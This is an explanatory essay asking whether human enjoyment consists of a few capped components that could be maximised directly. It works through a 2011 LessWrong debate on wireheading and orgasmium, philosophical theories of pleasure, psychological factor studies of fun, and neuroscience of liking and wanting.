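# Is human fun made of a few bounded parts, and could it then be maximised?

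## What is the claim that fun has only a few parts?

People enjoy many things, including food, sex, music, jokes, mathematical proofs, company and rest. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the enjoyment is as varied as its causes, and psychologists and neuroscientists now study the question too. One view is that laughing with friends and finishing a hard proof produce different feelings that merely share a name. Another is that both produce the same few sensations in different proportions. The answer matters for hedonism. LessWrong's *Hedonism*, a wiki entry on an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, defines it as a set of philosophies whose highest goal is to maximise pleasure, or more precisely pleasure minus pain. If enjoyment has only a few parts, and each part has an upper limit, then acting directly on the brain might produce the best experience a person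 can have, with no need for food, friends or proofs.

The clearest short statement of this argument comes from a LessWrong comment exchange around 2011 between two users, muflax and MixedNuts. Both assumed readers knew terms that a newcomer will not know.

### The vocabulary

Fun here means any enjoyment of an experience or activity. Writers on LessWrong often use the word more broadly, to mean everything a person values. LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, for example, counts aesthetic stimulation, pleasure, love, social interaction, learning and challenge among the many things a fulfilled life requires. Pleasure is narrower and means how good an experience feels. Psychologists also call it liking, and they distinguish it from wanting, since a smoker can crave a cigarette and get little pleasure from it. A component of enjoyment is a part that can vary independently of the other parts, and its ceiling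 is the highest level it can reach at one moment in a given brain.

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something they value as a means to something else. One commenter on muflax's *Why No Wireheading?* (2011) classed the taste of good food as a terminal value, and money, knowledge, beauty and athletic ability as instrumental values because they help a person get what they want.

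Wireheading means producing reward or pleasure directly, without the activities that normally cause it. The word comes from experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading?*, from an introductory site on AI risk, compares it to turning up a counter in an agent's head that determines how satisfied the agent is, without achieving any of the agent's goals. LessWrong's *Wireheading* gives a narrow sense, stimulating the brain's reward centre with electric current, and a broad one, using any method to maximise a good feeling without bringing about what people value. Heroin and gambling are everyday examples of the broad sense. The entry also warns that reward may occur without pleasure, so a wire might keep someone coming back for more without making them happy. The argument below concerns a wire that does produce enjoyment.

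Orgasmium, the limiting case, is a hypothetical being or quantity of matter whose only function is to feel as much pleasure as possible. It is also called hedonium, and *Hedonium*, on the effective altruism movement's discussion site EA Forum, credits that word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. Some people would welcome a universe full of it. According to LessWrong, others find the prospect so undesirable that they use it to argue that terminal values do not all reduce to happiness. Hedonistic optimisation is the general policy of choosing actions, or redesigning minds, to produce as much pleasure as possible. The pleasure can be one's own or everybody's, and muflax was mostly talking about one's own.

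### The exchange

The thread began with MrMind's *Natural wireheadings*, a post written as a formal request. MrMind addressed the forum's members as the people most likely to build a friendly AI, meaning a powerful AI that respects human values, and asked them to keep some simple pleasures available at every point in the future. The list included sex, eating, dancing, wood-carving, laughing in company, resting when tired, scratching an itch and the relief of emptying one's bowels. MrMind would count any future without them as a dystopia. MrMind made the request out of worry that the forum's most popular account of fun, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, was dangerously narrow. That account emphasises novelty and challenge.

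In one reply, muflax accused MrMind of confusing terminal with instrumental values. (The site now shows muflax's comments as anonymous, so the name comes only from other participants' replies.) muflax asked whether people would miss itching if they had cybernetic bodies that never itched but needed some other upkeep that felt even better than scratching. MrMind said yes, because MrMind valued the activities as well as the pleasure they gave, and could not see what would stop a person who dropped the activities from collapsing into orgasmium. MixedNuts called this a false dichotomy, saying that people can also value choosing and planning, solving problems, growth, variety, and mixed feelings that are better for being a little bitter or frightening.

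MixedNuts then gave muflax a thought experiment. You are alone in the universe and always will be. After centuries of work, you have finished your theory of everything and are ecstatic. You have two buttons. Button A resets your mind to its state thirty seconds ago and lets you live through those thirty seconds of extreme bliss again, repeating this for five minutes. Button B plays mildly funny videos of cats in anime costumes for five minutes.

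These details remove most of the ordinary reasons for refusing bliss. Nobody else needs you, and the great discovery has already been made. Each reset also erases your memory of the previous round, so boredom can't build up. That leaves a fairly clean choice between intense repetition and mild novelty.

For muflax the answer was "obviously" A, because A was the most fun. MixedNuts would probably have pressed B, but was sure of it only if B replaced the cats with a small new insight, such as another way to prove Pythagoras's theorem. Pressing A seemed wrong to MixedNuts in the same way that replacing all kinds of fun with one big orgasm seemed sad. Part of the intuition was that overcoming things has a value that nobody can get by attaching a feeling of triumph to eating a potato chip.

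When pressed for deeper reasons, muflax cited introspection. A couple of months earlier, muflax would have opposed orgasmium too. But when muflax traced the enjoyment of various activities, he or she found only a few components, probably fewer than five, and nothing nuanced or complex. Solving complex problems was enjoyable because it triggered the sensation of enjoying-to-learn, and muflax no longer had any other reason to program. If reading a dictionary had triggered the same sensation, muflax would have gone back to studying Latin.

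The evidence for ceilings was also personal. Years before, muflax had found a Best Movie, *Moulin Rouge*, and a Best Song, by the Japanese band Asian Kung-Fu Generation, and had listened to the song about 4,000 times in a row. muflax had since enjoyed a few things as much, but nothing more. muflax therefore thought it quite possible to maximise all the components of fun and be done, and wanted to go straight to the reward.

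MixedNuts reported a different experience. The day before, eating a peach and a pastry had involved comparing everything about their texture, taste and temperature, and had come with an uncontrollable urge to run a finger over every surface in the house. MixedNuts suspected that depression had flattened muflax's emotions. But muflax had not felt depressed for months, and thought fading enjoyment was a common experience, confirmed by happiness research. MixedNuts also wanted the dungeon as well as the cheese, because the challenge makes the prize worth more. MixedNuts gave the example of vegan Orthodox Jews who find the dietary laws too easy to keep, so they decide that some vegetables count as milk and others as meat in order to have something to keep apart.

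By this point the two were arguing about whether anything besides enjoyment matters, as well as what enjoyment is made of. In *Natural wireheadings*, muflax strongly suspected that they did not care at all whether values outside their own experience were fulfilled. MixedNuts would have shot muflax, and accepted torture for it, to prevent the press of a button that would destroy the world after both of them were dead. MixedNuts saw no more reason to restrict one's values to one's own experience than to the green parts of the universe.

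The best attempt muflax made to explain the disagreement away was an analogy with the game Dungeons & Dragons. The rules contain loopholes that give a character unlimited wishes. Players sensibly avoid them because they want to socialise and boast, and using the loopholes ruins the evening. A character inside the game would have no such reason and ought to take the wishes. On this account, the human aversion to shortcuts is a "security feature" that comes from genes or culture and serves them rather than the person, who may override it. MixedNuts replied by asking what had caused muflax's own reasons. This is a good reply because evolution also produced the liking for pleasure, so an argument that discredits values by their origin discredits that one too. In response, muflax conceded the point, but kept pleasure and dropped the other values because a minimal identity was more appealing, and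 admitted to being unhappy with this argument. Later in the thread, muflax withdrew the endorsement of wireheading altogether, pending a better understanding of terminal values.

### The argument in numbered steps

What muflax wrote in passing can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's enjoyment consists of a few components.
2. Each component has a ceiling.
3. What matters to the person is the enjoyment, and not its causes.
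4. So the person should drive every component to its ceiling directly.

Any one of the three premises could be false while the other two are true, and different evidence would show each to be false.

Suppose someone's enjoyment has five hundred components, each with a ceiling, and this person cares only about how things feel. Premise 1 is false of this person, yet most of the conclusion still holds, because the engineer just has a longer list to work through. In *Why No Wireheading?* muflax made much the same point, that someone who replies that fun is about feeling X and Y, not just X, is still describing wireheading. The small number of components therefore matters fairly little. It makes the recipe short enough to write down and makes it less likely that the engineer has forgotten something. The argument would have a more serious problem if there were no end to the components, or if the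 enjoyment of a peach did not divide into separable parts.

Researchers can test premise 1 by finding out which parts of enjoyment vary independently. Psychologists can collect many people's ratings of many experiences and look for the dimensions along which the ratings differ, and neuroscientists can look for interventions that change one part without changing the others. Introspection is much weaker evidence. Two people introspected and gave opposite reports, and the reports don't show whether their minds differ or one of them is a poor observer. Even muflax allowed that terminal values might be very hard to introspect on.

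Premise 2 fails for a person who has a single component of enjoyment, cares about nothing else, and can always feel more of it. Such a person could still pursue pleasure directly but would never reach a maximum, so no possible state would be "perfect orgasmium". The relevant evidence is whether reported pleasure, or the activity of the neurons behind it, levels off as the stimulus gets stronger.

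The Best Movie is only suggestive here. Several films tied for first place in muflax's ranking, as one would expect if they had all reached the same limit. But a coarse private scale would also produce ties, and a record that has stood for some years could still be broken. It would also be awkward if muflax was right, because an ordinary film would already have taken that kind of enjoyment as high as it could go, and a wire could only make it last longer or come more often. This fits muflax's complaint about boredom. Having watched over 90% of all the anime of any interest, muflax could rarely enjoy it any more and wished for one perfect entertainment that would stay perfect forever.

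MrMind rejected premise 3 for reasons that have little to do with the other two premises. *Natural wireheadings* describes simple pleasures, and MrMind didn't claim they were very complex. A commenter asked whether MrMind would mind being rewired so that looking up a fact felt like scratching an itch and exchanging ideas felt like sex. MrMind would mind, and objected to anything that broke the present correlation between brain states and the external world. Learning how many components fun has, or how high their ceilings are, could not settle that disagreement.

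People's considered judgements about cases where the feeling stays the same but the facts change do bear on premise 3. The commenter who separated food from money accepted that a semblance of pleasure is pleasure, but held that a semblance of power is not power, because a thorough wireheading would make people delight in knowledge and charisma they did not have. A similar thought experiment gave muflax the opposite result. When muflax imagined waking to learn that their whole life was a simulation and that everyone they had ever met was a sophisticated chatbot, the thought produced only slight disappointment. To muflax this was weak evidence of not caring about the world behind the experience, though muflax added that it might only reflect poor relationships with little in them to lose.

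Neuroscience bears less directly on premise 3. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, another LessWrong post of June 2011, draws on brain research to conclude that people do not act only for pleasure. That conclusion counts against a simple theory of motivation. But muflax's *Why No Wireheading?* replies to this kind of objection by arguing that someone who gets what they wanted and feels nothing has made a bad prediction, not discovered a value beyond feeling. Experiments can show that wanting and liking sometimes occur separately, but a further argument is needed to establish which of them reveals what matters to the person.

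Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. It also requires that more enjoyment is always better for the person who has it, which MrMind denied. MrMind said that some people reach a certain level of happiness and could stay there forever, and that they find the pursuit of more and more fun meaningless and a bit childish. muflax also assumed, without argument, that one brain could hold all its components at their ceilings at the same time. If deep calm and wild excitement are both components, and more of one means less of the other, then step 4 requires a state that no brain can be in.

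## Do all enjoyments share a single feeling?

In reducing enjoyment to fewer than five components, muflax assumed that very different activities produce the same few feelings. Many philosophers have failed to find even one feeling common to all pleasures. *The Two Facets of Pleasure* (Sizer, 2013) gives the examples of a tasty meal, a walk on the beach at sunset and an engrossing novel. All of them are pleasant, but it is hard to point to a sensation they share. Even within food and drink, the first taste of ice cream on a hot day, a sip of good cabernet and a bite of chilli that makes the eyes water don't obviously feel alike. If pleasures feel so different, what makes them all pleasures? Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem.

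Some philosophers think all pleasures share a feeling that is easy to miss. Others think pleasures have in common only the attitude of the person having them, such as being glad of the experience or wanting it. Which view is right affects the case for wireheading, because it determines how many components enjoyment has and whether pleasures from different sources can be measured in one unit, added up and maximised.

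### Many sources, one quantity

A long list of pleasures settles neither matter, as Jeremy Bentham's list shows. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, listed fourteen kinds of simple pleasure: those of sense, wealth, skill, friendship, a good name, power, piety, benevolence, malevolence, memory, imagination, expectation, association and relief. He called a pleasure simple if nobody could break it down into other pleasures. He split the pleasures of sense further into nine, one of which was novelty. But he proposed to value every pleasure by the same measures, starting with intensity and duration, so that a lawmaker could weigh a pleasure of skill against a pleasure of malevolence. Sizer reads him as holding that pleasures differ only in quantity.

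Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, is less sure that Bentham believed in a single feeling of pleasure. Heathwood points out that anyone who does believe in one thinks the causes of pleasure vary but pleasure itself does not. Bentham's headings mostly name causes, and so does MrMind's list of sex, wood-carving and scratching an itch. Every item on either list could still produce the same feeling, however long the list was.

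### Pleasure as something felt

Bramble (2013), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, defends the simplest view, that an experience is pleasant if and only if it contains one particular feeling. One reason to accept this view is that pleasantness seems to belong to the experience itself. When you smell jasmine as you walk past a garden, the smell seems pleasant before you have had time to form any attitude towards it.

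The obvious objection is that people can't find this feeling. The philosopher Fred Feldman says that the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing feels nothing like the cold, invigorating pleasure of a beer on a hot day. Bramble replies that the pleasant feeling is scattered through the whole experience in tiny amounts, rather than being a separate sensation. Each amount is almost too faint to notice alone, and the pattern may differ between the sun and the beer. Bramble suggests thinking of an orgasm to get some idea of the feeling in a large dose. If so, the feeling could exist even though nobody can pick it out of an experience like sunbathing. But then introspection offers little evidence for it, so the case for it rests largely on the faults of the other theories.

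Bramble also takes up J. N. Findlay's objection that if pleasure were merely a quality of experience, like loudness or sweetness, it would be an accident that everyone seeks it. Bramble answers that people want pleasure because they recognise, usually without conscious thought, that it is good. Bramble attributes the same recognition to a cat licking milk from a saucer, which is a strong claim about what cats can recognise.

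If Bramble is right, pleasantness is a single component, and the only quantity to maximise is the amount of that feeling. This theory is also the most compatible with orgasmium, since a mind might in principle contain a great deal of the feeling and very little else.

Shelly Kagan compared pleasantness to loudness. A symphony, falling rain and a bird's song sound different, and nobody expects to hear an extra noise common to all three, but a listener can still rank them by volume. Likewise, hiking and reading philosophy could differ in every other respect and still be ranked by pleasantness. Moen (2013), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, develops this idea into a theory in which pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension.

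Bramble objects that a tune turned down to zero volume is no longer there to hear, whereas an afternoon in the park can lose all its pleasantness and still continue. This shows that the analogy between pleasantness and volume is imperfect, but it doesn't weaken Moen's version much. A scale with pleasure on one side and pain on the other can include a neutral point, where a boring afternoon in the park would fall.

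On this view, too, fun has one component. But ranking experiences by pleasantness doesn't provide a unit for measuring it. Someone can know that the novel was more pleasant than the meal without knowing how many such meals would equal it. And if pleasantness is like loudness, nobody can produce it on its own, because it has to belong to some experience.

Roger Crisp's *Reasons and the Good* (2006) compares enjoyment to colour. Red and blue look nothing alike, but both are colours, and in Crisp's view the warmth of sunbathing and the sweetness of lemonade are likewise two specific ways of feeling enjoyable. Heathwood replies, in a review of the book, that a professional wine taster may get no pleasure from a wine after the hundredth taste and still classify it correctly. If the enjoyment had been part of the taste, the wine would now taste different and she might misclassify it. Bramble's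 theory handles this case more easily than Crisp's, because it allows the pleasant feeling to disappear while the flavours stay the same.

The colour comparison gives no common unit for enjoyment, since red is not more of a colour than blue. Crisp still thinks that people can rank enjoyments, and that a sensible judge could find *Pride and Prejudice* more enjoyable than any amount of lemonade-drinking. Heathwood finds it almost inconceivable that a psychological quantity could behave like that. If it did, adding up pleasures would be hopeless, because no amount of lemonade-drinking could equal the enjoyment of the novel.

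Labukt (2012), in *Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure*, argues that philosophers have dismissed the idea of a shared feeling too quickly. But if pleasures don't share one, Labukt thinks there are several "hedonic tones", or ways of feeling good. Many pleasures would blend more than one tone, which would help to explain why people struggle to identify the tones. This theory is the closest to what muflax reported, though it doesn't specify how many tones there are.

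Several tones need not share a unit, and their amounts may not be all that matters. Labukt notes that someone who believes in several tones can hold that variety or balance among them is valuable in itself. Eighty years of enjoying a warm bath would then be worse than eighty years of equal enjoyment from many activities. Labukt adds that this view doesn't follow from there being several tones and may be hard to justify. But if it is true, raising every component to its maximum might produce the wrong mixture.

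### Pleasure as an attitude

Feldman argues that enjoyments share an attitude rather than a feeling. On his view, to take pleasure in a state of affairs is, roughly, to welcome it or be glad that it is happening. This avoids the heterogeneity problem, because someone can have the same attitude towards reading *Jane Eyre*, getting a back rub, or endless other things. If gladness also comes in degrees that people can compare, all enjoyments can be measured on a single scale.

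Sizer reports a serious objection from Aaron Smuts, that Feldman has the explanation backwards. People welcome a back rub because it is already pleasant. Sizer adds that someone absorbed in a logic puzzle is probably not thinking about how glad they are to be doing it, and that the thought might spoil the fun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005, revised 2016) raises the cases of a pleasant nap and a diffuse good mood, where there may be nothing in particular to be glad about. Infants and animals are also a problem if they can't form the necessary thoughts.

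Feldman answers that the attitude doesn't require much intelligence, since his dog Pippin wags her tail when they are about to go for a ride in the truck. Sizer replies that there is as much reason to attribute pleasure to mice as to Pippin, and that a mouse's attitude must be closer to "yay" than to a thought about a state of affairs. An attitude that simple is hard to distinguish from a feeling of goodness, so a version of Feldman's theory that covers mice looks much like the theories it was meant to replace.

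Heathwood's own proposal is that a sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given time if and only if the person having it wants, at that time and for its own sake, that particular sensation to be occurring. The words "for its own sake" rule out cases like the sting of rubbing alcohol on a wound, which you might want only as a sign that the alcohol is working. The desire must also be for the particular sensation you are having, while you are having it. Suppose you long for the taste of Froot Loops, a sugary cereal you loved as a child, but find it far too sweet when you finally get some. You wanted that taste for its own sake, but you wanted it in advance and as a general type, so it doesn't count as a pleasure.

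The definition covers only sensory pleasure, though Heathwood hopes to treat other kinds similarly. It again uses one relation, which any number of sensations can enter into. One attraction of the theory is that it explains why pleasure and pain are opposites. Middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo are different sensations but not opposites, and it is puzzling how any two feelings could be. Wanting something and wanting it not to happen clearly are opposites. Heathwood argues that they are also commensurable, so pleasures and pains can go on one scale according to how much people want to have them or be without them.

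In Feldman's counterexample, a scientist makes himself dizzy for research and over time comes to want the dizziness for its own sake. Feldman thinks it may still not be pleasant. Heathwood disagrees, arguing that to want a sensation for its own sake is to be attracted to it, and therefore to like it and find it pleasant. He says this sounds odd only because most of us can't imagine wanting to be dizzy. His mother would make the same kind of mistake if she concluded that he can't be enjoying his vindaloo because it would cause her pain. The step from attraction to liking looks weak if "desire" includes an addict's craving for a drug that no longer gives much enjoyment. But Heathwood defines desire as simply favouring something, and in that sense the addict may not desire the drug's effects. This definition answers the objection, but it also makes desire very similar to liking.

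Bramble presses an objection that is harder to answer. The philosopher Daniel Haybron describes a refrigerator with a bad bearing, whose whine you have stopped noticing. When it cuts out, you realise that you have a headache and that the noise had been souring your day. If the noise was unpleasant all along, an experience can be unpleasant even when the person having it has no attitude to it, because nobody can want to be rid of a sensation they are entirely unaware of. Heathwood can allow that you might fail to notice a desire, but not that a sensation you don't notice could be a pleasure or a pain. In *Unknown pleasures*, Bramble (2020) reconstructs the very different replies that Heathwood and Feldman have since given, and argues that neither succeeds. The example is still open to doubt, since the whine might have caused the headache without being unpleasant to hear while it went unnoticed.

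If Heathwood is right, someone could produce pleasure directly by changing a person's desires without changing their sensations. Making a person want dizziness for its own sake, whenever they were dizzy, would make the dizziness pleasant.

### Four ways to count

Sizer draws on brain research to identify two components of pleasure, the eagerness of wanting and the satisfaction of liking. They normally work together, but she cites experiments in which researchers changed one without changing the other. She uses "pleasure" to mean the interplay of the two, not liking alone.

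Sizer's account helps explain an old disagreement. Epicurus distinguished the pleasure of satisfying a desire from the pleasure of having satisfied it, and philosophers still argue about whether pleasure is excitement or contentment. The main problem with the account is that addicts want a great deal and are miserable. Sizer uses this case to show that pleasure can't be wanting alone, but it also makes it odd to count wanting as half of pleasure. She doesn't say how to convert one half into the other, so there is no single unit of pleasure. Someone who accepts her whole account can still ask whether liking a meal feels the same as liking a novel.

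Sizer's two components don't contradict Bentham's fourteen pleasures, because the two of them are counting different things.

| Counting by | Two enjoyments differ if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | they come from different objects or activities | Bentham's fourteen simple pleasures |
| Feel | their pleasantness feels different | one feeling for Bramble, perhaps several for Labukt |
| Brain mechanism | different systems in the brain produce them | Sizer's wanting and liking |
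| Function | they do different jobs for the person or animal | Plato's single job, noticing a return to a healthy state |

The oldest scientific approach is to count pleasures by their function. Plato thought that every pleasure was an awareness of some need being met, including unnoticed needs such as a lack of knowledge. Aristotle thought that pleasure came from exercising a capacity well and without hindrance. Both could then treat eating and geometry as different pleasures of one general kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops an objection to Aristotle from John Stuart Mill, that this view wrongly implies that a terrible smell is pleasant when a keen sense of smell is working perfectly.

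The four counts need not agree. Two brain systems might produce feelings that nobody can tell apart, and one system might do several jobs. This matters because muflax's argument switches between counts. muflax counted by feel, using introspection, but the one component described in any detail, the sensation of "enjoying-to-learn", is named after a cause. Anyone who followed the advice to go straight to the reward would need to know about brain mechanisms, and even perfect introspection would provide only the count by feel.

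### How far to trust introspection

Introspection is probably far from perfect. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people make gross and lasting mistakes about their current experience, even when they reflect carefully in good conditions. In one example, his wife says he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely checks and denies it, but he thinks he is usually wrong, because she reads his face better than he reads his mind. He also suspects that most people have a poor idea of what they enjoy, and asks whether you are really happier eating out with your family than weeding. These are anecdotes rather than experiments. Someone could also say that he was angry about the dishes without consciously feeling it, in which case he made no mistake about his experience.

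The history of psychology provides better evidence. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, psychologists trained people to observe their own experience and report its basic elements. One question was whether pleasure is a sensation, a separate kind of mental element, or a tone that colours other elements. Bramble and Kagan disagree about something close to this. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure*, the answers didn't settle the question because they depended too much on which laboratory had trained the observers.

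Crisp's change of mind is a small example of this. In his workshop draft *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), he rejected Kagan's comparison with loudness, arguing that introspection reveals a common property in loud sounds but none in pleasant experiences. He explained pleasure by desire instead. Crisp (2006) published the finished paper under the same title, and in his book of that year he held that enjoyable experiences do have a common quality, that of feeling good. His enjoyments presumably hadn't changed much, so it is more likely that he had come to think differently about what would count as a common quality.

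The effort of examining a pleasure may make it harder to detect. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that concentrating on a task reduces brain activity that may include the representation of how good one feels. The entry presents this effect on introspection only as a possibility, but it would explain why some people look for the feeling of pleasure and find nothing, or find a bodily sensation instead.

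None of this favours either muflax or MixedNuts. If introspection tends to miss things, muflax may have overlooked some components and so found fewer than five. If it tends to turn up bodily sensations instead of pleasure, MixedNuts may have mistaken the many sensations of eating a peach for many kinds of enjoyment. Bramble uses the unreliability of introspection to explain why we fail to find a common feeling, but it is equally a reason to doubt anyone who claims to have found one.

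Both may also have been right, because they differ from each other. Heathwood and his mother get very different experiences from the same curry, and nobody thinks one of them must be mistaken. If people also vary this much in how many kinds of enjoyment they have, premise 1 is true of some of them and false of others, and muflax's plan would suit only people who are like muflax in this respect.

But the most likely explanation is that MixedNuts and muflax were counting different things. MixedNuts compared the texture, taste and temperature of the peach and the pastry. The wine taster still perceives all three after she stops enjoying the wine, so they are not the enjoyment itself. muflax was asking only what made activities enjoyable. Both reports would be accurate if a peach had hundreds of qualities that an attentive eater could tell apart but only one or two kinds of pleasantness. muflax's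 low number would still need support from something other than introspection.

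## How many components do psychology and neuroscience find?

Psychologists have counted between two and 27 parts of emotional experience, but they were counting different things, and some of them weren't studying enjoyment in particular. At face value, the low counts support muflax's view and the high one supports MixedNuts's.

### Counts from people's reports

The best-known low count comes from the psychologist James Russell's theory of core affect. In this theory, how you feel at any moment has two dimensions: valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated or calm you are). Excitement is pleasant with high arousal, contentment is pleasant with low arousal, and boredom is unpleasant with low arousal. According to *Assessments of Acoustic Environments by Emotions*, a paper on how people judge the sounds around them, self-report data have consistently shown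 these two dimensions.

Psychologists can agree on the number of components and still disagree about what they are. David Watson and Auke Tellegen also proposed two dimensions, but theirs are negative affect and positive affect, the second of which runs from sleepy and drowsy up to enthusiastic and excited. These are Russell's axes rotated by 45 degrees, so either pair can describe the same feelings. But anyone trying to maximise each component of enjoyment would need to know which pair to use. In Russell's scheme, only valence is worth raising and the best state might be very calm, while in Watson and Tellegen's the best state is energetic.

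Russell has acknowledged that his dimensions are not enough to describe full emotional episodes. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and agitated, yet people rarely confuse them. Winning a race and laughing until you cry might have the same valence and arousal but still feel different.

The count of 27 comes from Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner's 2017 study of people's reactions to short videos. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, which reuses their data, reports that the study had 853 participants and 2,185 clips. Some participants gave yes-or-no answers about 34 categories of emotion, with 9 to 17 people rating each clip. Others rated the clips on 14 nine-point scales, with nine people per clip. Cowen and Keltner concluded that the clips reliably produced 27 distinct kinds of emotional experience.

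The 27 include horror, disgust and boredom, so they aren't a count of the ways to have fun. The yes-or-no ratings also couldn't have revealed more than 34 kinds, because raters were given only 34 categories. And a category that people recognise need not be a component. Most people can recognise orange, but the eye has no receptor for orange, and amusement might likewise be a familiar mixture of other things.

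Other studies have looked at pleasant experiences alone. In *Varieties of joy-related pleasurable activities and feelings* (2002), 162 college students listed activities they enjoyed and rated how much each one made them feel 12 joy-related feelings. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together, produced three groups: cheerfulness, contentment and enchantment. Different kinds of activity went with different kinds of feeling, which suggests that the feelings differed in kind as well as in strength.

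McManus and Furnham (2010), in *Fun, Fun, Fun*, gave 1,100 people a questionnaire about their attitudes to fun and asked participants to tick adjectives describing a situation they had found fun. Factor analysis of the adjectives gave five types of fun, which they called sociability, contentment, achievement, sensual and ecstatic. Five is more than muflax's guess of "probably fewer than five", but some of these names, like most of Bentham's headings, name causes of fun. The attitude questionnaire also gave five factors, one of which was the belief that fun requires money, which is not a part of enjoyment. McManus and Furnham concluded that fun has different meanings for different types of people.

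People also tend to name causes when a researcher asks them about pleasure itself. In the first of five studies in Laurette Dubé and Jordan Le Bel's *The content and structure of laypeople's concept of pleasure* (2003), participants who gave instances of pleasure mostly described the objects, events or people that caused it. Dubé and Le Bel distinguished physical, social, emotional and intellectual pleasures. A McGill University dissertation, *The content, structure, and outcomes of differentiated pleasure* (2011), later set out to test the view that hedonic experiences produce four different types of pleasure. Ordinary people's sorting of pleasures into four groups is weaker evidence for that view, since they may be sorting the sources.

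### Fun as engagement and liberation

Oh and Pham (2022), in *A Liberating-Engagement Theory of Consumer Fun*, reduce fun to two "pillars". They use "fun" more narrowly than muflax did. They say a delicious meal or a beautiful symphony can be very pleasurable without being fun.

The researchers began by interviewing 21 people in New York and Las Vegas and collecting 145 written accounts from online workers, all about times when they "really had fun". The two recurring themes were hedonic engagement, meaning immersion in an activity purely for enjoyment, and a sense of liberation, meaning a temporary release from something such as work, parenting or a diet. A retired teacher described dancing in nightclubs as "total abandon". A mother whose children were away spent the weekend in pyjamas watching television, eating ice cream and raiding the children's Easter candy.

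Some of the best evidence for the second pillar comes from cases where people had less fun or none. Several students said that drinks with friends were less fun during exams. A woman who had been homeless since she was 12 said she had last had fun at an Indian fair when she was 10, though she could describe other pleasant experiences, such as talking with local children. Two casino dealers said that blackjack players generally had more fun at small-bet tables than at high-stakes ones, presumably because winning mattered less to them.

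To test the theory, Oh and Pham asked another group to describe a recent experience they had found interesting, and to rate how fun it was and how well 20 statements, such as "I was able to let go of things", applied to it. Across 188 usable responses, a model with the two pillars accounted for 67% of the variation in fun. Liberation had the larger coefficient, 0.72 against 0.41 for engagement. Novelty and the company of others seemed to add to fun by increasing engagement, while spontaneity and clear limits in time and place seemed to do so by increasing the sense of liberation.

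In the next study, 296 people described either a fun experience or a happy one. The model now accounted for about 42% of the variation in fun, and engagement had the larger coefficient. The drop may be partly because most people rated their experience near the top of the scale, leaving little variation to explain. Those asked for a fun experience rated it 6.56 out of 7 on average. Once the model controlled for the two pillars, more meaningful experiences were happier but slightly less fun.

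However, the two pillars don't divide pleasure into two components. Oh and Pham define one of them, hedonic engagement, as active immersion in a *pleasurable* experience, so it already includes the pleasure that muflax wanted to break down. Their theory explains how a fun evening differs from other pleasant evenings, but it is compatible with one kind of pleasure or with twenty. The model also estimates a separate contribution from each pillar, which is weaker evidence than showing that fun requires both.

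### Why the number keeps changing

Even if all these researchers had studied the same thing, they could easily have found different numbers of components. Suppose people rate their enjoyments on 12 scales, and a researcher adjusts the ratings so that each scale contributes one unit of variation, giving 12 units to explain. The first factor might account for 5 units, the second for 2, the third for 1.2 and the fourth for 0.9, with eight tiny factors sharing the rest.

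Researchers can count different numbers of factors in the same data without making a mistake. A common rule is to keep any factor that accounts for more than one unit, since a factor that explains less than a single scale doesn't simplify much. That gives three factors. A researcher who wants to explain at least 75% of the variation needs four, which together account for 9.1 units, or 76%. Another who ignores any factor that explains less than 15% reports two.

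The choice of scales matters even more. Researchers can't find a component that none of their scales measures. If they add five near-synonyms for "cheerful" to the list, cheerfulness will account for more of the variation even though nobody's feelings have changed. The 2002 study of students used 12 feelings, all related to joy, so it could not have found hundreds of components.

People reporting their emotions also have to fit what they felt to the options they are given. *Framing Subjective Emotion Reports as Dynamic Affective Decisions* gives the example of an unexpected gift from a close friend. "Surprised" captures the unexpectedness and "happy" captures the sense that your friend cares about you, so both are good answers. If the form offers only "happy", it misses the surprise, and the researcher may conclude that the gift felt like any other happy event.

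Factor analysis relies on differences in ratings, so it would miss a faint glow that every enjoyment contained to the same degree. Yet philosophers were looking for something that all enjoyments share. The method also often compares experiences across people, as when many people each describe one fun situation. Finding five types among those situations doesn't show that any one person can feel all five, and muflax's claim was about one mind.

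The ratings therefore give muflax only modest support. The studies of pleasant experience repeatedly find fewer than six groups, but their methods made a small number likely.

### Liking, wanting and learning

Neuroscientists can avoid some of these problems by studying rats, because those studies don't rely on questionnaires. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, neuroscientists at the University of Michigan, divide reward into liking, wanting and learning. Learning covers the associations and predictions that let an animal anticipate when a reward is coming. For example, learning is knowing from experience that a certain smell means fresh coffee, wanting is what draws you across the street towards the café, and liking is the pleasure of the first sip.

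A rat's face gives some indication of how much it likes a taste. A rat that tastes sugar water licks its lips and sticks out its tongue, and one that tastes something bitter gapes. Human babies react in similar ways. In a series of experiments, Berridge, Robinson and their colleagues destroyed nearly all of the dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, in the reward systems of rats. The rats no longer ate unless someone fed them, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar touched their tongues, so they had apparently stopped wanting food while still liking it.

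Researchers found the "hedonic hotspots" by injecting tiny amounts of an opioid drug into different places in rats' brains, giving the rats sugar water, and counting how often they licked their lips. In most places the drug either did very little or made the rats eat more without licking their lips more. In a few places, each about a cubic millimetre in size, it made them lick their lips much more in response to the same sugar water. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, places two of these hotspots in the shell of the nucleus accumbens and in the ventral pallidum, both deep in the front part of the brain. According to *The Experience of Pleasure*, which compares neuroscience with psychoanalysis, there are others in structures from the cortex to the brainstem.

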